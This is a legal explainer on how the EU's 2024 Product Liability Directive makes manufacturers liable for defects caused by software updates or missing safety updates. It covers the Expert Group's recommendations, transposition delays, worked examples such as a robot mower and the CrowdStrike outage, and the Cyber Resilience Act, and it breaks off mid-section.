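# Manufacturer liability for software updates under the EU Product Liability Directive

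## How manufacturers' liability came to extend past the sale

Product liability law decides when the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes. In the European Union, it has been based since 1985 on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024; the 2024 Directive) replaces it for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 2024 Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for longer. Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer could defeat a claim by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. The 2024 Directive removes that defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control.

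### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Liability for defective products is strict, so the claimant does not have to show that the defendant was careless. A manufacturer that tested its product thoroughly and followed every good practice in its industry still has to pay if a defect in the product caused the damage.

The 2024 Directive requires claimants to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them (Article 10(1)), as the 1985 Directive did. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires (Article 7), so an app that is merely slow is not defective. The damage must be death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health; damage to property; or the destruction or corruption of data (Article 6). Damage to the defective product itself is excluded, as is damage to data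 used for professional purposes or to property used only for those purposes. Only natural persons can claim (Article 5), so a company whose servers go down after a bad update has to rely on its contracts.

Outsiders have a hard time proving a defect in software, and Article 10 makes it easier. A court must presume that the product was defective if, for instance, the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

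Once the claimant has established defect, damage and causation, the defendant must prove one of the defences in Article 11 to avoid liability, for example that it never placed the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. The European Commission, in *Liability for defective products*, describes the aim of the rules since 1985 as a fair balance between the interests of consumers and producers, and the defences are a large part of how the rules protect producers.

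### The 1985 cut-off

The 1985 Directive tied a producer's liability to the moment it put the product into circulation, roughly when it first released the product to the market. Courts asked what safety people could expect at that moment. A producer had a complete defence, known as the later-defect defence, if it showed that the defect had probably arisen afterwards.

This rule makes sense for a kettle. After the sale, the owner may drop it, let it scale up or have it badly repaired, and the manufacturer can't prevent any of that. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), traced the rule to a view of trade in which physical objects reach the market through "a one-time action of the producer", who has no further control over them.

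Software can become unsafe after the sale, but the 1985 rules focus on the moment a product is put into circulation. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in March with sound braking software, then sends an over-the-air update in October that makes the car brake late. The owner crashes in November. Although the manufacturer wrote and installed the faulty code, under the 1985 rules it can argue that the car had no defect when it was sold. Or suppose a smart lock was secure when sold, but its maker left it unpatched for three years while burglars learned new methods. The maker can likewise argue that the lock was not defective at the time of sale. The Expert Group wrote that the focus on the moment of circulation "cuts off claims for anything the producer may subsequently add". The 1985 Directive also placed no duty on producers to monitor their products after release.

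The group also found other gaps in the law. Lawyers disagreed on whether software was a product, and on whether the answer should differ for embedded software, stand-alone software and over-the-air updates. If an update was downloaded directly from outside the European Economic Area, the victim typically had no importer within the area to sue.

The cut-off removed victims' no-fault claim under the directive, but they could still seek compensation through other routes that member states had kept alongside it. In many member states, the courts had developed a duty on producers to monitor products already sold. These other claims generally require fault.

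### What the Expert Group recommended

The European Commission set up the Expert Group as an independent panel in 2018, and its New Technologies Formation reported in November 2019. Key finding 14 dealt with the cut-off. Producers should be strictly liable for defects in emerging digital technologies even if the defects appear after the product went into circulation, for as long as the producer was still in control of updates or upgrades. The finding closes with a sentence that legislators did not follow: "A development risk defence should not apply." (This is the defence that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect.)

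The explanation divides such defects by their origin. Some result from the producer's interference with a product already on the market, for example through a software update. The report extends this rule to any digital component, content or service added to the product with the producer's assent, even if a third party supplies it. Other defects result from the producer's failure to interfere, when it does not supply an update or digital service that the product needs to maintain the expected level of safety. The producer would be liable for missing updates only within the period in which it was obliged to supply them. The experts pointed to an EU sales law of the same year, Directive (EU) 2019/771, under which a seller is responsible for updates for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect them.

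The main argument for extending liability past the sale concerns who controls the risk. The old rule released producers from liability for defects that arose after the sale because control had passed to the buyer. That reason no longer applies when the producer still decides what code runs in the product. The experts recognised that control is a matter of degree, since a product may also depend on other people's data, its own learning and the user's settings.

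A second ground is equal treatment of digital and physical goods, which the report calls functional equivalence. Digital content now does much of what only tangible objects did in 1985, so a person injured by defective software should be no worse off than one injured by a defective brake cable. The older reasons for strict liability also apply to digital goods. It spreads the cost of an injury across all buyers of the product and gives the producer a motive to prevent injuries.

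Key finding 3 lists ways in which existing law can misallocate a loss, including a failure to place it on the "cheapest cost avoiders", the people who could have prevented the harm at least expense. The idea returns in a discussion of self-driving cars, where some argued that the producer fits that description and others replied that the owner still decides when and where to drive. The passage on updates does not use the idea, although it would have been useful there, because a manufacturer can write one patch for all the units it has sold, while most owners cannot write one at all.

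Key finding 14 rules out the development risk defence for the whole class of technologies. Its explanation supports a narrower rule, which would withhold the defence only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The two rules may have nearly the same effect for products that learn or depend on a changing network, but the difference gave legislators some room to argue that the case for abolishing the defence was incomplete.

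### The case against the report

The fullest criticism came from Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to the proposals surrounding the update rule but not to the rule itself, and they called the extension of producers' duties into the period after the contract commendable. They preferred strict liability for a clearly identified party who profits from a technology and controls its risks, a regime that rests on much the same idea.

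One argument against regulating "artificial intelligence and other emerging digital technologies" as a single category was that it is too mixed, since it includes prostheses, trading software and vacuum cleaners. On this view, lawmakers should regulate one class of application at a time. The 2024 Directive largely avoids this problem for updates.

The Directive's rule applies to all software and depends on the manufacturer's control, so courts do not have to decide whether a product counts as AI.

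Bertolini and Episcopo also criticised the plan to base operators' strict liability on whether a technology is high or low risk, and to add that liability to the producer's. The victim of a self-driving car crash might have claims against the producer, a service provider, the owner and the driver, and might end up suing the weakest of them. The 2024 Directive creates no such operator liability. Where several businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 allows the victim to hold them jointly and severally liable, so she can claim the whole sum from the manufacturer.

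Bertolini and Episcopo's doubts about evidence have held up better. The report proposed reversing the burden of proving a defect where proof would be disproportionately difficult or costly. They answered that such a vague threshold would produce different results in different countries, and that a victim given a pile of technical logs would still need an expert to read them. Article 9(6) partly addresses the problem of technical logs by letting courts order evidence in an easily understandable form. But Article 10(4) still uses a vague threshold, "excessive difficulties". The law firm Reed Smith found in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Finland and Sweden had already used less demanding wording in their proposals, which is the divergence Bertolini and Episcopo predicted.

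They also noted that people seldom sue under the 1985 Directive over advanced products, because the sums at stake are small compared with the cost of a case. A longer period of liability does little to help someone whose claim is too small to be worth bringing. The new law makes small claims somewhat easier because it covers property damage of any amount, and Article 5(2) allows one person to bring claims on behalf of many. Whether that is enough will depend more on litigation funding and national procedure than on the directive.

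### From recommendation to directive

In a February 2020 report on AI, the internet of things and robotics, the Commission suggested that lawmakers revisit the notion of "putting into circulation", since products may change after sale. Its September 2022 proposal for a new directive already contained the exception for updates and missing updates. The Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 23 October 2024, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November.

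| Subject | Expert Group, 2019 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Same liability for digital and tangible products | Taken over: software is a product (Article 4(1)) |
| Defect from an update | Producer liable while in control of updates | Taken over (Article 11(2)(b)) |
| Missing update | Producer liable, within the period for which it owes updates | Taken over without that time limit (Article 11(2)(c)) |
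| Development-risk defence | Should not apply | Ban dropped: the defence stays (Article 11(1)(e)), but states may depart from it under Article 18 |
| Proof of defect | Burden reversed where proof is disproportionately hard | Weakened to a rebuttable presumption (Article 10(4)) |

Of the two departures in the middle of the table, keeping the development-risk defence favours manufacturers, while omitting the time limit on missing updates favours claimants, at least in theory.

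### When the law applies

The 2024 Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (Article 2(1)). Placing on the market means the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of business. The 1985 Directive continues to govern earlier products (Article 21), though it is harder to say which directive applies when an old product receives a new update.

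A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 moved the date in Article 2(1) one day earlier, closing a gap between the new law and the old. The original text applied the new law to products placed on the market *after* 9 December, while Article 21 kept the old law only for products placed on the market *before* 9 December. Read literally, the two provisions left products first placed on the market on 9 December under neither law.

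Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive (Article 22), and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, and the Netherlands and Slovakia, which were on course to finish in the autumn, may have too.

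In February 2026, the German government proposed what it called the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability law since 1989 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It passed the law that day, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The new rules apply from 9 December.

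Austria is well behind in transposing the directive. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October, and the consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky could find neither a government bill nor a vote on the parliament's website. He advises software makers to act as though the new law already applied, arguing that the directive leaves Austria little room to vary its rules. The advice is prudent for manufacturers, but it offers less reassurance to an injured person whose case is going to court.

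### Claims in a state that is late

The 2024 Directive does not apply directly in the member states (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party, so a claimant in a state that is late in transposing the Directive cannot rely directly on Article 11(2) against a private manufacturer.

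A claimant can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive. Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to do this as far as they can, but they need not interpret a statute against its clear meaning. This might bring software within a national definition of "product" that does not mention it. It will probably help less against a statute that plainly grants the later-defect defence without an exception for updates, which is the provision that a claimant suing over an update most needs to overcome.

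If that fails, she may be able to sue the state. Under *Francovich* (1991) and later cases, a state must compensate people for loss caused by its failure to implement a directive, if the directive was meant to give them rights and the breach is serious enough. *Dillenkofer* (1996) established that taking no measures by the deadline is serious enough in itself. Article 5 expressly gives injured people a right to compensation, so the difficult part is causation. The claimant would have to show that she would have won against the manufacturer had the law been in place.

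The Commission can also act against late states. In September 2026 it sent letters of formal notice over several other directives and gave governments two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Such proceedings put pressure on governments but do not compensate the injured person. She can still claim in contract or for negligence in the meantime, because Article 2(4)(b) preserves those claims. She may also benefit from a law passed late. Austria's draft covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so if parliament keeps that date, the new rules could apply to products sold during the delay.

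## How to judge liability for a defect introduced by an update

Where the 2024 Directive applies, a court can judge a claim over a bad update in four steps:

1. Check that there is a product, that the claimant is a natural person and that the Directive covers the loss (Articles 4(1), 5 and 6).
2. Decide whether the update was within the manufacturer's control (Article 4(5)).
3. Decide whether the product was defective, judged at the time it left that control (Article 7(2)(e)), and whether the defect caused the loss.
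4. Ask whether the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence (Article 11(1)(c)) or whether Article 11(2) removes it.

Control comes before defect because it affects the date as of which the court assesses the product's safety. Article 11(2) comes last because it removes a defence but does not create liability. A claimant who shows that the manufacturer sent an update in March and that she was hurt in April must still establish defect, damage and causation before any defence matters.

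### Product, claimant and loss

Software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the supplier's servers (recital 13), so a change made on a server can be a defective update even if the user downloads nothing. Software can be hard to distinguish from a service, which the Directive does not cover. The European Law Institute suggests asking who primarily uses the software (*Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, 2026). Someone who checks a mole with an app is using a product. A patient whose hospital uses an AI system to analyse her tissue sample receives a service from the hospital, but the AI system is still its developer's product, and she can claim against the developer if it is defective.

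The claimant need not have bought anything. A passer-by can claim, and so can an insurer that has paid the victim and taken over her rights (Article 5(2)(a)). Companies cannot claim for their own losses, even when the property is private in practice. The European Law Institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023) gives the example of a family that owns its building through a company for tax reasons. If a faulty thermostat update burns the building down, the company has no claim under the Directive.

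The exclusions for professional use are stricter for data than for property. If someone uses a laptop for both work and family photographs, the laptop is covered, but any files she uses for work, even partly, are not (recital 22). She also has no material loss if she can restore the files from a backup at no cost (recital 20).

The exclusion of damage to the defective product itself also covers damage that a component does to the product containing it, if that product's manufacturer integrated the component or controlled its integration. So if an update to a phone's own operating system ruins the phone, the owner must rely on contract law. If an app that she installed on her own initiative ruins it, she may be able to claim the price of the phone from the app's maker. The European Law Institute objected to this distinction in 2023, pointing out that a driver whose defective tyres damage her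 car could claim if she had bought the tyres separately but not if they came with the car.

The Directive does not cover purely economic loss (recital 24), which is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, such as money lost through flawed investment software. Earnings lost because of an injury are covered.

### Control over the update

A manufacturer controls an update if it supplies the update itself, or authorises or consents to someone else supplying it (Article 4(5)(a)). It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through a third party (Article 4(5)(b)). A carmaker that sends new braking software to its cars from its own servers clearly has control.

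The rules on control also cover related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions (Article 4(3)). Recital 17 gives the examples of live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. A related service within the manufacturer's control counts as a component of the product. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, gives the example of a car's navigation system that shows the wrong speed limit and causes an accident, for which the carmaker may be liable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warns carmakers that they are liable alongside the software manufacturer for faulty digital services under their control. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

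Liability is harder to judge when the defect is in a third-party app. Recital 50 gives the example of a television whose manufacturer presents it as including a video app, though the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective and causes damage, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's maker, even though the defect arose after the television reached the market.

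Suppose the buyer installs a karaoke app that the television manufacturer has never mentioned. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an app's installation merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting the app. The app is therefore outside the television manufacturer's control, so the injured person has to claim against the app's maker, whose software is itself a product (recital 36).

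An app store run by the television manufacturer falls between these cases. If the manufacturer tests each app and each new version before release, it will find it hard to deny that it authorised them. If it only scans them for viruses, it can argue that it did little more than make installation possible. The Directive does not specify how much checking amounts to authorisation.

An attacker might also steal a manufacturer's signing keys and send malicious code as an official update. The manufacturer would not have supplied that code or consented to it, so the claimant would do better to argue that the poorly protected update system was itself a defect. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective (recital 32), and the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability (Article 13(1)).

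### Does the ability to send updates keep the whole product under control?

Article 4(5)(b) leaves open whether a manufacturer that can update a machine's software keeps control of the whole machine or only of the software.

The wording of recital 19 favours the view that a manufacturer who can still supply updates after a product reaches the market keeps control of the whole product. The recital describes what remains within the manufacturer's control as "it", meaning the product. Article 7(2)(e) also refers to control "over the product". Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) takes the same view. *Software providers beware*, on the German technology site heise online, goes further and suggests that a manufacturer able to provide updates can be liable for "any defects that occur".

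The main support for the view that only the software stays under the manufacturer's control is Article 11(2). It removes the later-defect defence only for defects due to a related service, software, a lack of necessary updates or a substantial modification (a change large enough for the product to count as new). If the power to send updates were enough to remove the defence for every defect, this list would be pointless for any product with an internet connection. Recital 50 similarly refers to later defects that result from "software or related services within their control". *Germany*, from the law-firm network World Law Group, describes the rule in these narrower terms. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* also describes the software as what may stay under control, but it is written for software manufacturers and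 does not deal with hardware.

The drafting history is ambiguous. The Commission's 2022 definition of "manufacturer's control", which the European Law Institute reproduced in its 2023 comments, covered only what a manufacturer authorised. Legislators later added the ability to supply updates. They may have wanted to treat the whole product as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it, or they may only have wanted to fix a problem with missing updates. The draft already removed the defence for missing updates, but it is hard to see how a manufacturer could "authorise" an update that nobody made.

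Academic commentary does not settle the point. Wagner writes in one passage that a manufacturer loses the defence if it retained control over the product, and in another that it loses the defence if it controlled the service that caused the defect. The second, narrower reading better fits his general principle that liability follows control over the risk, because a software update cannot stop a bolt from rusting. The European Law Institute observes in its 2026 paper that manufacturers often retain control over software products, but does not say what this means for the mechanical parts of a connected machine.

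It is probably best to read each provision separately. Control over the whole product can affect the date of the safety assessment under Article 7(2)(e), while Article 11(2) removes the defence only for the causes it lists. On this reading, if a bolt rusts through four years after sale, the manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that the bolt was probably sound at the start.

The choice between the two readings matters more when expectations rise. Suppose a mower's blade guard was long enough by 2027 standards but not by 2031 standards. If the manufacturer still controls the whole mower, the claimant can ask the court to apply the later standard. The manufacturer would reply that the defect arose only when expectations changed, and the claimant would answer that the guard had always been too short. A faulty update is different because the defect is in the software, which the manufacturer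 controls on either reading.

### Defect at the time the product left control

Under Article 7(2)(e), the court must consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer was still sending updates on the day of the accident, the product had not yet left its control. The sensible course is then to ask what safety people were entitled to expect that day. Article 7(2) allows this because the date when the product left the manufacturer's control is only one of the circumstances the court must take into account.

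The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so an unusually anxious owner's expectations do not raise it. An accident after an update does not prove a defect, and neither does a coding error. The European Law Institute notes that software errors are to a large extent unavoidable and that the law does not demand absolute safety. But the claimant may not need to find the faulty line of code or show how a competent programmer would have written it, because the definition of a defect allows a court to look at how the software behaves.

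Some updates make a product less safe in one respect and safer in another. A carmaker might make automatic braking less sensitive, so that cars no longer brake for shadows but react later to some pedestrians. Wagner argues that courts can't judge a design choice like this without comparing its costs and benefits. Germany's Federal Court of Justice does so in design cases, while France's Court of Cassation has refused to weigh risks against benefits in cases about medicines. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the point, courts in different countries could disagree about whether the same update is defective.

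A product should be easier to judge defective if it fails to meet its manufacturer's own specification. The European Law Institute wanted the Directive to state that any departure from the safety requirements of a product's design is a defect. Legislators did not add this, but a court will usually find it hard to explain why the public should expect less safety than the manufacturer specified.

A manufacturer can't avoid liability for a dangerous update by warning users in the release notes, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe (recital 31). It also can't exclude its liability in the terms that users accept before installation (Article 15).

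Two further rebuttable presumptions may help the claimant. The court presumes a defect if she shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered (Article 10(2)(b)). Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect (Article 10(3)).

### When the later-defect defence falls away

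A manufacturer that sold a sound product and later made it defective with an update can easily meet the terms of the defence in Article 11(1)(c), but Article 11(2)(b) removes that defence. The other defences in Article 11 remain available.

Article 11(2) applies to any "economic operator", a term that includes importers, but only the manufacturer's control matters. An importer of mowers can therefore be liable for an update that the manufacturer sent from Japan, even if the importer never saw it and could not have stopped it. This gives the victim someone to sue within the EU.

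### A worked example: the robot mower

Suppose a manufacturer places a robot mower on the market on 11 January 2027 and Marta buys it for her garden. When someone lifts the mower, its blade stops within one second, as the manufacturer's specification requires. On 6 March 2029 the manufacturer sends an update that makes the blade take four seconds to stop. On 14 April Marta lifts the mower to free a branch, and the blade cuts her hand. Treatment costs her 6,000 euros, she loses 8,000 euros in earnings, and a court would value her pain and suffering at 4,000 euros, for a total of 18,000 euros.

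The mower is a product, Marta is a natural person, and the Directive covers her injury. Whether she receives the 4,000 euros for pain and suffering depends on national law (Article 6(2)), so in a country that does not compensate pain and suffering she would receive 14,000 euros. She can't recover the cost of repairing the mower under the Directive.

The manufacturer sent the update, so the update was clearly within its control. To prove the defect, Marta can have an expert time how long the blade takes to stop and compare it with a neighbour's mower that never received the update. Four seconds is well outside the specification and longer than people should have to expect from a machine they may need to lift. A cut hand is a typical result of a blade that keeps turning, so the court presumes causation.

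The manufacturer can prove that the mower was not defective in January 2027. Under the 1985 cut-off, that proof would probably have defeated Marta's claim, but Article 11(2)(b) now removes the defence, so she wins. If the court finds her partly at fault, for example because she ignored the noise of the spinning blade, it may reduce the award (Article 13(2)). A reduction of a quarter would leave her with 13,500 euros.

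The result changes if the update had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose it only redesigned the menu, and the blade kept spinning because Marta had removed the lift sensor. The update was still within the manufacturer's control, but she has not shown that it made the mower defective.

### When a supplier wrote the faulty code

Suppose a software firm with nine employees wrote the blade-control code and the mower manufacturer sent it out in the March update. The manufacturer remains liable for the whole mower, including components integrated within its control. The supplier is also liable, because its defective component made the mower defective (Article 8(1)(b)). The supplier avoids liability if it proves that the mower's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect (Article 11(1)(f)), for instance because the manufacturer had asked for slower braking to save the battery.

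The manufacturer and the supplier are jointly and severally liable, so Marta can claim the full 18,000 euros from either of them, though she can't collect it twice. If the supplier is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears that loss.

A manufacturer that has paid Marta can seek reimbursement of all or part of the sum from the supplier, known as recourse (Article 14). National law determines how much. If the supplier were held 90 per cent responsible, the manufacturer would recover 16,200 euros and bear 1,800. The European Law Institute criticised leaving recourse to national law, partly because the rules of evidence may differ between Marta's claim and the manufacturer's. A manufacturer could lose to Marta because the court presumed a defect, and then have to prove that defect in full against its supplier.

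Under Article 12(2), the manufacturer loses its right of recourse against the supplier of a software component if the supplier was both a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market and had a contract in which the manufacturer waived recourse. The size limit is broadly fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or balance-sheet total, counting any partner and linked companies.

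If the waiver is valid, the manufacturer in the example bears the full 18,000 euros. Marta can still sue the supplier, because a contract between the two companies can't limit her rights. Small suppliers therefore need insurance even if every customer has signed a waiver. If a supplier grew from 40 employees when it delivered the first version to 60 when it delivered the faulty update, the parties may dispute which date counts. The reference to placing on the market favours the earlier date, unless the court treats the update as a new component.

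### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The 2024 Directive does not apply to that event, but the same failure in a version first marketed in 2027 would be a good test of the rules.

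CrowdStrike would have little basis for disputing control or invoking the later-defect defence, because it sent the update itself. It could argue that a crash makes software useless but not unsafe, but that argument fails where the crash leads to physical harm. As Wagner explains, a product is also unsafe if its mere failure to work harms life, health or property. Claimants might try to sue Microsoft too, but allowing another company's software to run on Windows is not in itself consent to that software's updates.

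Most claims would fail at the first step:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's lost revenue and overtime bill | No | The claimant is a company and the loss is purely economic |
| A stranded passenger's hotel bill | No | She is a natural person, but the loss is purely economic |
| A freelance designer's corrupted client files | No | He uses the data for professional purposes |
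| A patient's injury after a postponed operation | Yes | Personal injury, if she can establish defect and causation |
| A family's corrupted photographs | Yes, but often worth little | Private data; compensation for sentimental value depends on national law |

The patient has the strongest claim, but causation would be difficult to prove. She would have to show that the crash delayed her operation and that the delay made her condition worse. If the hospital had no backup system, that would not reduce CrowdStrike's liability to her (Article 13(1)).

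The airline and the passenger would have to rely on contracts and other law, including the EU's rules on air passengers' rights. Wagner sees no good reason to exclude commercial property, because national law then has to fill the gap with a second system of liability. Even if the directive covered commercial property, it would not cover all of the airline's losses, since a cancelled flight does not damage the airline's property.

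## How to judge liability when a security update was never supplied

Under Article 11(2)(c) of the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer also loses the later-defect defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" that it could have supplied. Yet recital 51 states that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates.

### Liability without a duty

Both statements can be true because a duty applies before anyone is hurt, while this liability arises only afterwards. The Directive doesn't let an owner demand a patch or an authority fine a manufacturer for failing to write one. A company that abandons a smart speaker the day after selling it owes nothing under the Directive unless the speaker becomes defective and causes damage that the Directive covers. Similarly, the Directive doesn't order carmakers to fit good brakes, but it makes them pay when defective brakes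 cause a crash.

A manufacturer might object that this liability amounts to a duty to supply updates. If it must pay for every fire that a patch would have prevented, it will have to write the patch, and it can't contract out of the liability (Article 15).

For dangerous products sold in large numbers, the objection is largely right about the practical effect. Suppose a patch costs 200,000 euros and the manufacturer expects ten fires without it, each costing 40,000 euros. It will write the patch, because paying the claims would cost twice as much. If it expects only two fires, paying 80,000 euros in claims is cheaper, and the Directive allows this. The manufacturer can also choose another remedy, such as a recall. A duty to update would require the patch in both cases. The pressure to update is intended, since one purpose of strict liability is to give manufacturers a financial reason to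 prevent harm.

### Was an update necessary to maintain safety?

Article 11(2)(c) refers to safety in general, whereas recital 51 is mostly about cybersecurity. The difference matters for an app that begins to miscalculate insulin doses when phones move to a new operating system. No attacker is involved, but the app needs an update to stay safe, so the article's wording covers this case. A manufacturer could argue that legislators had only security in mind, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from the provision itself. The broader reading is therefore more likely to prevail.

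The word "maintain" implies that the product was safe to begin with. If it was defective at the time of sale, the later-defect defence fails and the claimant doesn't need Article 11(2)(c). Many security flaws are hard to classify because the weak code was there from the first day and only the method of attack is new. A claimant can argue that the product was always defective, and the manufacturer will answer that it was as safe as anyone could expect until the attack became known. Recital 51 describes missing updates as a failure to respond to "evolving cybersecurity risks", which suggests that legislators thought of such defects as arising later. A careful claimant will plead both that the product was defective when sold and, in the alternative, that it became defective later because no update was supplied.

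An update isn't necessary merely because it would improve the product. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one, or an update, is already available or appears later. Recital 35 justifies this rule on the grounds of consumer choice and innovation. Without the rule, if a manufacturer added a second temperature sensor to its new heater, every owner of the old model could use the change as evidence that their heater was defective.

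The new version can still be relevant under this rule. If, according to the release notes, an update stops strangers from switching on the heater, a court can consider the notes alongside an expert's tests of the old version. Courts must also take a recall into account (Article 7(2)(g)), although a recall does not in itself create a presumption of defect (recital 34).

According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the European Commission's guidance on cybersecurity law is that manufacturers deciding when to release a fix should weigh the vulnerability's severity, the ease of exploiting it and the possible harm against any genuine reason for a short delay, such as fixing several flaws at once in a slightly later release. Cost and commercial strategy do not on their own justify leaving a known flaw open. Freshfields advises manufacturers to document these decisions to support future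 defences. Such records would help more against a negligence claim than against a claim under the Directive, which has no defence of reasonable delay, but they could still help to show how quickly people were entitled to expect a fix.

### Could the manufacturer have supplied it?

Recital 51 excludes liability for a missing update where supplying it was beyond the manufacturer's control. For example, a heater with no network connection and no data port can't receive a patch, though a court might find the design itself defective.

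Liability is less clear when a manufacturer ends support, dismisses its engineers and switches off its servers. The manufacturer can argue that it no longer has the ability to supply updates. The claimant will reply that a company can't escape liability by giving up an ability it could have kept. This reply is persuasive if the company is still trading and could hire a contractor, but weaker if the only supplier that understood the code has closed.

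A manufacturer might also pass the source code to another company that agrees to maintain the product. If the manufacturer can still supply updates through that company, it keeps control, because control under Article 4(5)(b) includes the ability to supply updates "via a third party". If it publishes the code and has no further role, it has a better argument that its control has ended.

### Updates that the owner did not install

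Recital 51 gives an owner's failure to install an update as an example of something beyond the manufacturer's control, so the later-defect defence is then available again. Recital 55 treats the same conduct differently, applying Article 13(2) to allow a court to reduce or disallow liability if the injured person negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented or lessened the damage.

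The two recitals are consistent if the outcome depends on when the defect arose. If it arose after the sale and the manufacturer offered a fix, the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence and owes nothing. If the product was defective from the start, the defence fails, and the owner's neglect can only affect the amount of compensation under Article 13(2).

A manufacturer must also have offered the update in a way that an ordinary owner could act on. It would struggle to blame an owner for missing an update that it posted on its website without telling anyone. Its position is much stronger if the owner switched off automatic updates.

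### When a hacker is the immediate cause

Under Article 13(1), a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. The manufacturer may have a claim against the hacker under national law, but it will rarely find a hacker who can pay.

The claimant still has to show that the product was defective. A successful attack doesn't prove this, since people aren't entitled to expect a household appliance to resist every attacker. She must also show that the missing update caused the damage. If the hacker got in with a password stolen from her email account, the update would not have prevented it.

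### Update duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The duty to supply updates comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation that applies directly in every member state and covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. During the support period, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and distribute security updates free of charge (Annex I, Part II). Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default and let the user opt out.

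The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time (Article 13(8)). Manufacturers must set a period that reflects expected use, so five years is a minimum and not the standard length. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) finds the same emphasis in the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends (Article 13(19)).

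The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users (Article 14). These reports may help a claimant prove when the manufacturer knew of a flaw.

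The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, including those on updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed that date in July 2026. Products placed on the market earlier are subject to these duties only if they are substantially modified on or after that date (Article 69(2)). The reporting duty covers them even without such a modification. A heater first supplied in March 2027 therefore comes under the 2024 Directive but not the Act's update duties. Its owner can claim for a missing update but can't rely on a breach of those duties to prove the defect. Cars and medical devices are outside the Act and have their own cybersecurity rules.

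A breach of the Act can help a claimant because products that breach mandatory safety requirements are presumed defective (Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Directive). Cybersecurity requirements count if they are relevant to safety (recital 34). In a claim over a fire, a duty to fix a flaw that lets strangers overheat a heater should qualify, but a duty to fix one that only reveals the owner's name would not.

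Defendants can argue that Article 10(2)(b) refers to a *product* that does not comply, whereas the update duties in Part II of the Act's annex are addressed to *manufacturers*. A court will probably reject this technical distinction, because Recital 31 of the Act describes the two laws as complementary and expressly mentions liability for a lack of security updates. Recital 46 of the Directive also describes the presumption as a way to reinforce the link between safety rules and liability rules. Even so, the manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that a mechanical cut-out kept the heater safe whatever its software did.

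### How long does the exposure last?

Article 11(2)(c) omits the time limit that the Expert Group recommended for missing updates. There are three candidates for one.

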